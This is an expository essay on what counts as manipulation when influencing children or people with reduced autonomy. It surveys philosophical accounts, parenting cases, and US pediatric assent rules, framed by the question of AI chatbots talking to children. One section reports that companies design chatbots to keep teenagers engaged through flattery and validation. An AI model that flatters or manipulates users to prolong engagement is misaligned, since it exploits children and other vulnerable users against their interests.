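# What counts as manipulation when an AI system addresses a child or another person with immature or reduced autonomy

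## What manipulation is, and why children are a hard case

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually regard as open to moral objection. Rational persuasion means offering reasons and letting the other person judge them, while coercion means making a threat too serious for a reasonable person to resist. Much ordinary influence falls between the two, and philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about which parts of it count as manipulation. Most of their definitions assume that the person being influenced has a fully developed ability to reason. Children are still developing that ability, and some adults have lost part of it to dementia, a stroke or another condition. Both groups now talk to AI systems, often alone, so what counts as manipulating them has become a practical question.

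### Everyday tactics and two questions

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026), illustrates the middle ground with an invented pair, Irving and Tonya. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. His arguments have failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty about her plan or nag her until she gives way. He might also threaten to sulk or end the friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail), or lead her to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting).

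These tactics are all called manipulation, but they have less in common than that suggests. Tonya will almost certainly notice if Irving nags her, whereas gaslighting depends on her not noticing. Emotional blackmail makes the actual consequences of her plan worse, while gaslighting changes her opinion of herself without changing those consequences. Whether a tactic is manipulative also depends on the circumstances. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, she may be right to feel guilty, and Irving may not be manipulating her by prompting that guilt. Children appear in examples of this kind mainly as the manipulators. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) lists a child who nags his parents for an ice cream and a group of adolescents who enforce the group's norms by peer pressure.

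Noggle separates two questions about such tactics. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, if a theorist defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, then nobody could innocently influence anyone except by argument. Few adults would accept that restriction for themselves, and it would make raising a two-year-old impossible.

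Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the circumstances. Noggle's test case is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Some conclude that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Others hold that it is wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that it is presumed wrong, but in some settings, such as a feint in a football match, the presumption lapses and the manipulation doesn't count against the act at all. In *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, Hohl (2025) mentions a parent who lays out two sets of clothes so that a toddler has the illusion of choice and does not throw a tantrum over getting dressed. Hohl offers this as a plausible instance of acceptable manipulation. On the pro tanto view, the parent still had some reason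 to look for a more honest method, while on the prima facie view the parent may have had none.

When manipulation is wrong, the usual explanations are that it harms people, undermines their autonomy (their ability to govern their lives by their own reasons and values), or treats them as devices to operate. Harm cannot fully explain the wrong, because people object even to manipulation that benefits them. Autonomy is a less obvious explanation when the target does not yet have much of it. Manipulation can also increase a person's autonomy overall, as in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example where a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later widens her options. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not a distinct kind of wrong and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. That view would suit children in one respect, since a child can have rights against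 deception long before she can reason well.

### The main accounts

Answers to the identification question fall into a few groups. According to the bypassing-reason view, manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning. On the pressure account, pressure short of coercion, such as guilt or nagging, is enough for manipulation. On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. Some philosophers hold that manipulators gain influence by exploiting a vulnerability that makes the target less able to resist.

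The families overlap, and each fits some of Irving's tactics better than others. Trickery accounts fit gaslighting well but nagging badly, and pressure accounts do the reverse. In one of the earliest philosophical analyses (1978), Joel Rudinow argued that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the objection that this definition doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better judgment. But it is doubtful whether a small child has a better judgment to choose against.

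Other philosophers doubt that any strict definition will succeed. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the concept is combinatorially vague. Deceptiveness, pressure, play on non-rational impulses and several other features all bear on whether an act is manipulative, but none is necessary or sufficient by itself. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, whose instances resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. At its centre he puts the metaphor of working a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more an influence acts on the target's inner mental processes, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, is hidden, has unwanted effects and departs from what people would expect in the situation.

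A graded concept of manipulation has some appeal when the target's abilities also come in degrees. A lullaby works on a baby's psychology in a way the baby cannot see, but its effects are welcome and nobody finds the singing out of place, so on Cohen's features it is a weak case of manipulation or not a case at all. But the concept supplies no threshold, and a court, or a company that writes rules for a chatbot, needs one. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so even a strong resemblance to the clear cases would not settle the evaluation question. Anne Barnhill and Cass Sunstein take a more practical approach. Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, it is enough to identify the feature that provoked the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation.

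### Immature autonomy

Immature autonomy is the partial and still developing ability to weigh reasons, form values and govern one's own choices. A four-year-old, for example, can choose whom to sit beside but not which school to attend. According to *Circumscribed autonomy*, a paper on children, care and custody, very young children lack the experience and knowledge to make momentous decisions, and many people wrongly infer from this that children can make no informed decisions at all.

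The ability also develops gradually. Hohl makes this point against the philosopher Matthew Clayton, who compares children to comatose patients. Clayton argues that parents must not settle a child's religion or way of life before she can decide for herself, just as surgeons must not give an unconscious man a nose job he never asked for. Hohl replies that children, unlike comatose patients, take part in forming their values while their reason is still developing. A toddler starts asking "why" at two or three, and a child of four or five may already have questions about the nature of God.

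The ability also varies with the matter at hand. Bagattini (2025), in *Leave them kids alone?*, contrasts a toddler with a tablet, whose privacy mostly means keeping basic personal information from strangers, with an adolescent who uses a social media profile to manage friendships and an identity. Bagattini draws on Samantha Godwin, who argues that age alone never justifies paternalism (interfering with or steering someone for their own good without their consent) and that only a demonstrated lack of the relevant capacity can. Medical ethics has a similar idea for patients of any age, defining decision-making capacity as the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice. A patient may have it for one choice but not another, or have it in the morning and lose it by evening.

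People with reduced autonomy can differ a good deal. A six-year-old can follow a short reason and object to an unfair rule, but she has little experience against which to check what an adult tells her, and she depends on adults for nearly everything. A fifteen-year-old can often follow an argument as well as an adult, and Hohl leaves teenagers out of her category of "children". On Bagattini's account, adolescents may lack stability. Their capacities can be limited or uneven, so the same boy may reason well about a history essay in the afternoon but badly about a quarrel at midnight. Young people are also more open than adults to peer pressure and to online designs that reward them for staying.

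An adult with dementia has diminished capacity, meaning a reduced ability to make a particular decision, but she differs from a child in two ways. She has a lifetime of settled values, which people who influence her can respect or betray, and she will not mature and later look back with approval on what others did for her. The law also treats adults and children differently. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland 2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many Western jurisdictions presume adults capable of making their own medical decisions, but extend this presumption to children only sometimes, when they meet certain criteria. It classes very small children and people in the advanced stages of dementia as easy cases, because it is fairly obvious that they cannot decide for themselves. The difficult cases lie in between, and include the six-year-old, the fifteen-year-old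 and many people in the early stages of dementia.

### The dilemma

Hohl observes that few people have tried to work out the ethics of debate with people who are not fully rational. Part of the difficulty is that the standard accounts of manipulation, including the bypassing-reason view, lead to conclusions about young children that hardly anyone would accept.

1. An influence is manipulative when it gets round the target's reasoning.
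2. A very young child brings little reasoning to most choices.
3. Perhaps getting round someone's reasoning requires a working capacity for the influence to avoid. Then the child has almost nothing to get round, and it is nearly impossible to manipulate her. A babysitter who keeps a two-year-old in bed with talk of a monster in the corridor has not manipulated her.
4. Perhaps it requires only that the influence works by some route other than reasoning. Then almost everything that moves the child is manipulation, including a hug and a cheerful voice at bath time.

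Two of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry give opposite results for young children. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, of which the target is unaware and could not easily become aware. A two-year-old could not easily become aware of most of what her parents do to shape her day, so this definition, read literally, counts the whole bedtime routine as manipulation. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits the target's capacity to act on reasons and turns it against itself. That capacity has barely formed in a two-year-old, so his definition would count very little as manipulation of her.

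Defining manipulation as the exploitation of vulnerability solves only half the problem. The definition can apply to children, who clearly have weaknesses to exploit. But those weaknesses include trust, inexperience, dependence and a wish to please, and nearly everything adults do for children works through them. A girl believes the stove is hot because her grandmother said so. If playing on a weakness is enough for manipulation, the grandmother has manipulated her. One could reply that exploiting a weakness means using it unfairly, and that the grandmother was fair. This reply is sensible, but it depends on what makes a use unfair, which a definition of manipulation should help explain.

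The pressure and trickery accounts have a milder form of the same problem. Parents impose small penalties all day, from a stern look to an early bedtime. The problem is somewhat less serious for the trickery account, since a false belief is false at any age, but it is harder to say which fears or attachments are faulty in a six-year-old.

Hohl describes a similar moral dilemma. Because children lack full autonomy, one might think that adults have to manipulate and coerce them in some ways, and are permitted to. One might also think, for the same reason, that adults should be extremely cautious about influencing them at all. The dilemma becomes less acute as children get older, but it doesn't disappear. A fifteen-year-old can reason well enough that a manipulator would have reasoning to bypass, but the puzzle returns on subjects and at times when their judgment is unsteady.

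A satisfactory account of manipulation has to distinguish it from teaching and comforting, and it cannot do so by technique alone. A nurse speaks softly and holds a six-year-old's hand so that she keeps still for an injection. A stranger in a park does the same to get her to leave with him. Both influence the child through much the same psychological process, so the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in whose interests the influence serves, whether what the child comes to believe is true, or whether she ends up better able to judge for herself. A good teacher also relies on a pupil's trust, but partly to teach her how to check what teachers tell her.

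An account of manipulation can also be too broad. Sarah Skwire argued that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller suspected manipulation because poorer consumers made choices that the economists thought irrational. She called this contempt, and Noggle takes her criticism as a warning. Adults could treat a teenager's friendships or an old man's spending in the same way, and use the charge of manipulation to take away choices that the teenager or the old man was entitled to make.

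### Why conversational AI raises the question

A chatbot adapts each reply to what the user has just written and is available at any hour. It often has no reliable information about the user's age, so it may treat a child the way its developers meant it to treat an adult. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* urges parents to tell teenagers that companies design many AI models to keep users on the platform longer through flattery and validation.

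The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Yet almost half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or an AI companion, according to a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). Much of the use is personal. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students in the same age range and found that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help with stress and loneliness (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Parents do not always know that their children use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers say they use them, while only about half of parents say their teenager does.

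## Bypassing reason, and a parent who steers a young child

Hohl describes two cases of ordinary parenting that make a good test for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. In the first, a parent avoids a tantrum by offering a toddler two sets of clothes. The toddler does pick her outfit, but she doesn't get to decide whether to wear one, and the question about outfits keeps her from noticing. In the second, a parent wants a child to share a religion, or a secular outlook such as veganism. The parent explains why they live that way, says they would like the child to do the same, and tells stories that support it. Hohl thinks this second parent need not be manipulating anyone.

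### Literal bypassing and hidden influence

On the most literal reading, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without the target deliberating at all. Philosophers illustrate this with hypnosis, behavioural conditioning and subliminal advertising, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people almost certainly exaggerate how well such methods work. Neither parent bypasses reason in this sense, because the toddler looks at the red and blue jumpers and chooses one, and the vegan's child listens to an argument. The literal reading does apply to one way of passing on a religion. A boy who has joined in grace at every dinner since before he could talk may be a Christian before he knows there was anything to decide. Hohl regards this as conditioning and thinks it wrong, although she does not object to families who simply celebrate Christmas together.

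But hardly any everyday manipulation meets such a demanding standard. Irving's guilt trips and gaslighting all pass through Tonya's deliberation, so they wouldn't count. A mother's remark to her five-year-old that Grandpa is watching from heaven and will cry if the child stops going to church wouldn't count either.

The hidden-influence definition of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum sets a lower bar for manipulation, since it depends only on whether the target notices the influence or easily could. Under it, offering a toddler two outfits is manipulation, because she cannot see that her parent has replaced the question of whether to get dressed with that of what to wear. A parent who says openly "I'd like you to be vegan, and here is why" is innocent, or mostly so, since the child may not be aware that he is moved partly by his wish to be like his mother.

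Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for this definition in adults, because they are manipulative but impossible to miss. The same problem arises with children, since a father who announces that he won't speak to his son until the boy gives up meat again is hiding nothing. Children also raise a problem of their own, because how easily someone could become aware of an influence depends on her abilities. If the standard is the toddler's own abilities, the whole bedtime routine counts as manipulation again, and that verdict follows from her age more than from anything her parent does. If the standard is a typical adult's abilities, the trick with the outfits no longer counts as manipulation, but neither does any crude trick a stranger might play on a four-year-old, since an adult would see through both.

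Defining manipulation as hidden influence can give odd results. *Benign Manipulation in Education* (Inon, 2022) retells a story from a parenting website about a couple who lived a mile from their small son's grandparents. After visits they drove him home by a long route, sometimes for 30 or 40 minutes, until he fell asleep. At two and a half he asked why it was so quick to get to his grandparents' house and so slow to get back. His parents' conduct had not changed, but it was now less hidden. By this definition, the drive was most manipulative when he was a baby and became less so as he began to wonder about it. That seems the wrong way round, because few people would say that anyone manipulates a baby by driving him to sleep, whereas a boy who asks about the route has some claim to an answer.

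Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield instead look at whether the manipulator conceals a purpose. Their approach has the advantage of making the verdict depend on what the parent does. The parent with the outfits appears to ask about the toddler's taste but is trying to prevent a tantrum, which makes the question manipulative, while the vegan is open about her purpose. However, a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't conceal his purpose either, and parents conceal many harmless ones, as when a mother suggests a trip to the playground without mentioning that she wants her son tired by seven.

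### Non-rational influence and worse deliberation

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts" how she makes decisions or forms preferences and goals. On one interpretation, a manipulator slips non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. The toddler enjoys being asked her opinion and is distracted by comparing jumpers, but neither the pleasure nor the distraction is a reason to get dressed. By that standard, her parent manipulates her. The same is probably true of a religious parent who relies on candles, singing and an obvious happiness at prayer, and of a vegan who asks her son to imagine how the calf feels.

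This is far too broad. By the same reasoning, graphic warnings about smoking would be manipulative, and so would most appeals to the Golden Rule, which rely on people imagining themselves on the receiving end. It is hard to see how anyone could teach a young child not to hit her brother without asking how she would like it. The obvious fix is to count fitting emotions as rational, so that appealing to pity for the calf is legitimate if pity is the right response to what happens to calves. But the account then needs a way to tell fitting appeals from unfitting ones, which is close to the question it was meant to answer. The word "perverts" is also a problem with toddlers, because it implies that the manipulator diverts them from a normal way of reaching decisions, and a toddler has not yet settled into one.

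Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo define manipulation by whether an influence damages or exploits reason, rather than whether it bypasses reason. Their definitions are similar but seem to imply different answers about the outfits.

For Hanna, manipulation, or at least some types of it, uses non-rational means that change the target's deliberation for the worse. Whether a parent manipulates a toddler by asking which of two jumpers she wants therefore depends on what her deliberation is compared with. If it is compared with how she deliberates while working up to a tantrum, choosing a jumper may be an improvement, and the parent does not manipulate her. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it subverts anyone's rationality. The reason to get dressed is that it is cold outside, and the parent's question has nothing to do with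 the cold, so it is probably manipulation on Gorin's definition.

According to Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The toddler gets dressed, as she should, but she does it because she likes the red jumper, which sounds like the wrong reason. However, she wasn't trying to respond to the cold, so her parent had little to interfere with. Renzo's definition has the attractive consequence that the same trick becomes more clearly manipulative as the child grows and starts trying to respond to such reasons.

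These definitions are hard to apply to a religious parent because there are several notions of a reason, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises in general terms. Suppose a mother tells her daughter to share her sweets because God wants people to be generous. If only objective reasons count, whether the mother's influence tracks reasons depends partly on whether God exists, and neighbours who disagree about religion will also have to disagree about who is manipulating whom. Gorin and Renzo can avoid this because both require the manipulator to act deliberately, and this mother sincerely believes what she says. But sincerity would also clear a father who frightens his son with hellfire and fully believes that it awaits the boy.

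An adult can also use trickery to give a child an excellent reason. In Rousseau's *Emile*, which Inon discusses, the boy Emile doubts that astronomy is good for anything. The next day his tutor takes him for a walk before lunch and pretends that they are lost. Emile, hot and hungry, bursts into tears, though only a small wood hides them from the town. The tutor wants him to discover that astronomy helps people find their way. Emile learns something true, and the reason is a good one, but the tutor staged the scene. A definition of manipulation based on tracking reasons does not easily explain what was manipulative about it.

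All these accounts describe how an influence enters someone's mind. But a person who tells a story about a calf, or about God, can also invite the listener to argue with it or forbid them to. When the listener is four, that seems to matter at least as much as how the story influences them.

### What there is to wrong in a young child

Even for adults, the claim that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy is disputable. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, since the manipulator usually depends on her making it. This describes the toddler with the two outfits well. Young children have little autonomy yet, so if manipulation wrongs them, it must damage something other than autonomy.

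One candidate is the child's future autonomy. Hohl takes the common-sense position to be that parents may shape a child's values as they please, provided that she reaches adulthood able to choose her own life. The two outfits pass this test easily, and so does most religious upbringing. *Paternalism towards Children* (Grill 2018) raises several doubts about giving future autonomy so much weight. It isn't clear, for instance, why a person's options should be widest at eighteen when she might be better placed to use them at thirty. Appealing to the grown child's approval doesn't help much either. David Archard has pointed out that such approval can be self-justifying, because the upbringing may produce the adult who approves of it. A test based on future autonomy also seems to miss small wrongs in the present. A parent who lies to a four-year-old about what happened to the dog is unlikely to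 damage the adult she becomes, so if the lie wrongs her, it wrongs her as a child.

Grill's own answer starts from the child's present will. He argues that from about the age of seven, most children's wills work in much the same basic way as an adult's, although what they want is often short-sighted. He draws on Amy Mullin, who holds that children under ten have some autonomy in some areas. They can have stable commitments and the self-control to act on them, know what helps or hinders them, and feel confident of succeeding. Behavioural psychologists have also found that adults' preferences shift with the setting and often contradict one another, which weakens the contrast with children. If people should respect an adult's will despite this, it is harder to explain why they may ignore a child's.

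Grill therefore concludes that paternalism toward children needs the same kind of justification as paternalism toward adults, but that the justification is available more often. Children are less prudent than adults, so they gain more from interference. Interference also tends to burden them less, since they have few long-term plans to disrupt and are used to other people being in charge. Grill adds that they are used to this partly because of how adults already treat them. So a parent needs a reason to dress a toddler who doesn't want to be dressed, but cold weather is a sufficient reason. The justification is strongest when the parent makes up for something the child cannot yet do, such as foreseeing how she will feel at the bus stop.

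Grill's argument is most persuasive for schoolchildren and has less evidence behind it for toddlers, since the studies he cites mostly concern children aged seven and over. *The Duty Against Paternalism* offers a way to include toddlers by treating freedom, rather than autonomy, as what is worth protecting. It argues that only rational creatures can be autonomous, but young children and even animals can be free, so people have reason to respect even their defective choices. That explains why a parent might prefer offering a toddler two outfits to pulling a jumper over her head. But it doesn't explain why settling a child's religion should be more serious than settling her bedtime, which restricts her freedom every night.

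Independence, the third candidate, is meant to explain that. It concerns a person's relations with others, and she is independent if nobody coerces or manipulates her into her ends. This definition is circular here, because it uses manipulation to explain what manipulation violates. Clayton gives it the further content it needs by adding that nobody should usurp another person's place in deciding what her life is for. A child can be wronged in this way before she is able to decide, just as an heir can be wronged by someone who spends her money before she comes of age.

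### Clayton's comatose patient

Clayton compares children with comatose patients to argue about how to treat people who cannot consent yet but will be able to later. Surgeons who are tempted to reshape an unconscious man's nose can wait until he wakes up and ask him. A young child will likewise become able to judge religions and ways of life, so her parents can wait too. If they enrol her in their religion before then, she will have reason to complain as an adult that they made this decision without her consent.

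This rules out a motive more than a list of activities. In one of Clayton's examples, two children both eat meat at home. One child's parents want only to provide a balanced diet, while the other's want to raise a carnivore. On his view, only the second couple fail to respect their child's independence. Similarly, parents may send their daughter to a religious school because it is nearby, but not because it teaches the faith they want her to have. In *Independence for Children*, Clayton (2025) says that a young child is entitled to an upbringing based on ideals and reasons that she can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values she holds by then.

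Swift describes a related restriction in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*. Swift thinks that parents have authority over children because children need a close, loving relationship with particular adults who are also in charge of them. That relationship requires some spontaneity and openness, so an atheist may tell her son what she believes so that he knows who she is, even though he may well end up agreeing. But she oversteps her authority if she sets out to make him an atheist. Swift also notes that children need to identify with their parents in order to become autonomous, but that this identification makes it harder for them to think differently from their parents.

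A common reply to positions like these is that children cannot grow up without influence. Tillson (2018), in *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, agrees that a policy of no influence is barely conceivable, since a child whom no adult raised would die or, at best, grow up feral. He also doubts that children have a natural plan that would unfold correctly if adults left them alone. In an example he borrows from Ken Robinson, children are naturally well suited to picking pockets, and adults do well to discourage it. But Tillson does not conclude that all influence is acceptable, because someone could admit that influence is inevitable and still try to minimize it, or tolerate it only as a side effect. The inevitability of influence does not refute Clayton, because his neutral parents influence their children all day and rule out only one particular reason for doing so.

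Hohl's more damaging reply is that children take part in forming their values, while a comatose patient takes part in nothing. This suggests that Clayton has confused trying to influence a child's values with imposing values on her. The surgeon can only impose, because an unconscious patient can't discuss a nose job. A parent can offer a child a view, hear what she thinks of it and accept that she may not adopt it. Clayton could answer that a four-year-old who asks "why?" has to judge the answer by standards she learned from the person answering. That is true, so taking part is not enough by itself, and much depends on how the parent conducts the conversation.

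### Influence without control

Hohl distinguishes attempts to influence from attempts to control. A parent who tries to influence a child presents an outlook as better than the alternatives but leaves open whether the child will adopt it, while a parent who tries to control her aims to ensure that she does. Tillson makes a similar point against the communication scholars Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin, who suspected that wanting to change other people involves wanting to dominate them. A negotiator who talks someone out of suicide wants very much to change that person's mind, but it would be strange to call this a wish to dominate.

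Since a parent's aims are not visible, Hohl lists five process conditions, which show from the outside whether a parent is respecting the child's independence. A parent must

- encourage the child to ask questions and reflect;
- be truthful about the outlooks they discuss;
- impose no sanctions on the child for disagreeing;
- not instruct the child to make an outward show of loyalty to the parent's values; and
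- treat other people's values with respect.

The vegan mother may tell her son what happens in a slaughterhouse, in terms suited to his age. She must not tell him that one sausage will make him ill if she knows it won't. If he eats the sausage at a birthday party, she is allowed to be disappointed but not to punish him. She should not have him recite the case against meat to his grandparents, and she must also speak decently of neighbours who barbecue meat. Hohl adds that parents must not use their children as instruments, for example to express the parents' own convictions.

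Each condition is necessary, but meeting them all is not sufficient. Parents may not teach outlooks that are objectively harmful to children, however politely they do it. Some doctrines also require parents to teach them in an authoritarian way, and Hohl thinks that parents must not teach those either. This rules out the sincere father's teaching about hell, because if doubt is one of the things that lead there, he can hardly encourage his son to ask questions. The conditions also rule out what Emile's tutor does, since he is not truthful, at least if they extend from values to lessons about astronomy.

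Hohl says the conditions don't require parents to debate constantly with their children, only to avoid posing as authorities who know everything. This is a reply to critics who might find the conditions too academic for everyday parenting. The conditions rarely matter below the age of two or three anyway, because a child who cannot understand a view can hardly be talked into it.

The parent offering the two outfits intends to control the outcome, because the toddler is going to leave the house dressed. If control were always wrong, this would be worse than the religious case. But Hohl's line applies to values about which reasonable people disagree, and she accepts that adults may even use force to stop a child from running into the road. Her line therefore marks out a part of the child's life that nobody else may settle, rather than defining manipulation, and the rest is left to Grill's kind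 of weighing.

Inon suggests assessing benign manipulation in that remaining area by its consequences, its effect on each party's understanding of the situation, and whether it breaches the trust between them. Offering the toddler a choice of outfits does well on all three. The morning goes more smoothly, she rightly believes that she chose the red jumper, and she is unlikely to feel betrayed if she hears about it when she is ten. If her parent instead asked whether she wanted to get dressed and then dressed her regardless, she would learn that adults ask questions without caring about the answers. This is one reason medical ethics has a rule against offering children sham choices.

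### Whether a dependent child can say no

Hohl's distinction faces a serious objection. A young child relies on her parents for food, affection and nearly everything she knows, and, as Swift says, she has no realistic way to leave. When a parent tells her "I would love you to share my faith", she may feel that much depends on her answer, even without a threat. The child will very probably go along, however careful the parent is. If so, attempts to influence a child are always attempts to control her, and the distinction does not apply to the one relationship Hohl designed it for.

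Part of this objection is mistaken, because someone can be almost certain to agree without being controlled. A pupil who follows a sound proof will almost certainly accept the theorem, but the teacher who gave it has not dominated him. Whether the child is controlled depends on what would happen if she disagreed. If she can tell her parents that she doesn't believe in God and still get the same bedtime story, their influence may be enormous without amounting to control.

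But the child also has to know that she could disagree safely, and here the objection has more force. Hohl first responds that control depends on what parents intend, not on the effects they can expect. That seems too easy on parents, because a father may intend only to influence his daughter while knowing that even a slight frown will decide the matter. Hohl accepts that the difference in power is a real problem, and she does not rely on intentions alone.

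Hohl's solution is a background condition that no parent may be the only or the dominant influence on a child's values. From an early age, the child must spend a significant amount of time with other adults whose influence the parents do not control, such as neighbours, godparents, relatives or friends. Choosing people known to agree with the parents is not enough. Most adults feel awkward discussing religion with someone else's child, so parents will probably have to permit and encourage it. An atheist must let such a friend make the case for Christianity to her son, though she may also argue for atheism. She may step in only if the views are harmful, as when someone defends hitting children. Hohl thinks that being confused by what he hears can do the boy good, because he has to start comparing views.

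This solution has weaknesses. Parents still choose the neighbours who come to dinner, and they decide which opinions are too harmful to allow. A four-year-old will not give a godfather's word the same weight as her mother's, so adding voices does not give them equal influence. Hohl concedes that the views a child ends up with may not be fully her own. She claims only that the child is much less likely to adopt one person's views naively. The condition also works over years, so it can do little for a child in a single conversation.

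Even so, the background condition answers the objection better than an appeal to intentions can. A girl who has heard her aunt say at dinner that there is no God, and has seen that her parents still love the aunt, has evidence that people can disagree with her parents without losing their love. Her parents could hardly have given her that evidence by assurances alone. The condition also changes Hohl's theory more than she acknowledges. If parents have to reduce their own power whatever their intentions, then whether an influence is controlling depends partly on the child's situation, and even an adult with excellent motives can have too much power over a child.

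### A standard for anyone who addresses a child

Under the resulting standard, an adult may try to change a child's mind, and may use stories and feelings to do it. The adult must be truthful, welcome questions and make it safe for the child to disagree, in ways she can recognise at her age. The adult must also leave room for other people in her life and should never try to become the only person she listens to. The more she depends on the adult, the more actively the adult must carry out these duties, because even a sigh can then act as a penalty. The standard does not depend on how much reason the child already has, which is where the bypassing accounts ran into difficulty.

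The standard is stricter for outsiders in one respect. Parents may use a small trick to get a toddler dressed because they are responsible for her and the trick serves her. As Swift remarks, nobody thinks it acceptable to raise someone else's child in one's own religion, and the same goes for many lesser liberties that parents take. A shop assistant who holds up two toys and asks the toddler which she wants is using the same technique as her parent did with the jumpers, because the question keeps her from wondering whether she wants a toy at all. But the assistant is not responsible for her, and the trick serves the shop.

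## Pediatric assent, and a child asked to join a medical study

A medical researcher who wants a child to join a study is in much the same position as the shop assistant. She isn't responsible for raising the child, and the study mostly serves other people. In medicine, the practice is to seek the child's assent, meaning affirmative agreement, in terms the child can understand, along with a parent's permission.

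Suppose that Nora is nine, has asthma, and dislikes needles. A team studying the genetics of asthma wants a tube of her blood, which won't help treat her. A month later she arrives at hospital with a high fever, and a doctor wants a tube of her blood to check for a dangerous infection. If she refuses both times, the researchers will normally have to stop, but the doctor may go ahead.

### What researchers must obtain

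In the United States, the main rule covers studies that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. Parents give permission and the child gives assent, in place of the consent an adult would give. Section 46.402 of the regulations defines assent as the child's "affirmative agreement to participate in research", and failure to object doesn't count. HHS guidance adds that the child must actively show her willingness, rather than just follow directions without resisting. If Nora holds out her arm because a nurse told her to, she hasn't assented.

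This requirement partly addresses the worry that a dependent child cannot say no. According to *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks*, children find it difficult to refuse even when they know they may, and a child may stay silent because her parents have already agreed and she feels intimidated. The paper recommends extreme caution before enrolling a child who stays silent. Under the requirement, Nora might still say yes to please her mother, but adults can't count fearful silence as agreement.

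Under section 46.408, an institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves a study, decides whether the children are capable of assenting. The board considers their ages, maturity and psychological state, and can judge the whole group or each child separately. There is no minimum age. An adolescent who understands about as much as an adult should get similar information. A younger child like Nora can have a view about the needle without understanding genetics. For younger children, HHS suggests concentrating on what taking part will be like, including how long it will last and whether it will hurt.

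A board can waive assent if the children's abilities are so limited that nobody could reasonably consult them, if the study offers an important direct benefit to their health that they cannot get outside the research, or if the study meets the conditions for waiving an adult's consent. The first two grounds don't apply to Nora, who can talk about the blood sample and will gain nothing from it.

Her agreement isn't enough by itself. Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, explains that the parents' permission protects the child and checks the power of the person asking, so assent does not have to meet the same standard of understanding as an adult's consent. For a study with minimal risk, which a single blood sample probably is, the board may accept one parent's permission. Riskier research that offers the child no direct benefit generally needs permission from both parents. If parents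 are unlikely to protect the child, as in some research on neglect or abuse, the board can replace their permission with another safeguard. A child in state care must have an advocate with no other tie to the researchers or her guardian before she joins certain riskier studies. The advocate is a little like the outside adults in Hohl's background condition, but the advocate's job is to watch the people who want the child's agreement.

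### Treatment, and the rule against sham choices

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995) extends assent to ordinary medical care. The Academy doubted that parents can really consent on a child's behalf, because people who consent express something about their own beliefs, values and goals. Parents can only give permission, which leaves room for the child to express something too. Assent, in the Academy's view, should include at least four elements. The clinician should

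- help the child reach an awareness of her condition that suits her stage of development;
- tell her what to expect from the tests and treatment;
- assess how well she understands the situation and what is influencing her response, including any inappropriate pressure to accept; and
- ask her to express whether she is willing to accept the care.

The Academy reaffirmed these elements in 2016. The third makes clinicians responsible for noticing how other people, and presumably they themselves, are influencing the child's decision. The Academy mentions manipulation only in its account of informed consent, where patients should choose "without coercion or manipulation". For assent it refers to inappropriate pressure, which suggests that some pressure on a child is acceptable, but it doesn't explain how to tell acceptable pressure from inappropriate pressure.

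The Academy attaches a condition to the fourth element. Adults should ask for a child's view only if they intend to weigh it seriously, and if she will have to receive the care despite her objection, they should tell her so and not deceive her. Under this rule against sham choices, the doctor on the night of the fever shouldn't ask Nora "Shall we take some blood now?" if he will take it whatever she answers. He can tell her he has to take some, then ask which arm she prefers and whether she wants to watch.

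The choice of arm resembles the toddler's choice of jumper, since in both cases an adult has settled the main question and left the child a smaller one. But Nora, unlike the toddler, knows the main question is settled. If the doctor used the choice of arm to keep her from noticing that a needle was coming, he would be doing what the toddler's parent did, and the rule would forbid it. Doctors probably have to meet a stricter standard than parents do on an ordinary morning, partly because a nine-year-old can understand the truth and partly because she will need to believe the next doctor.

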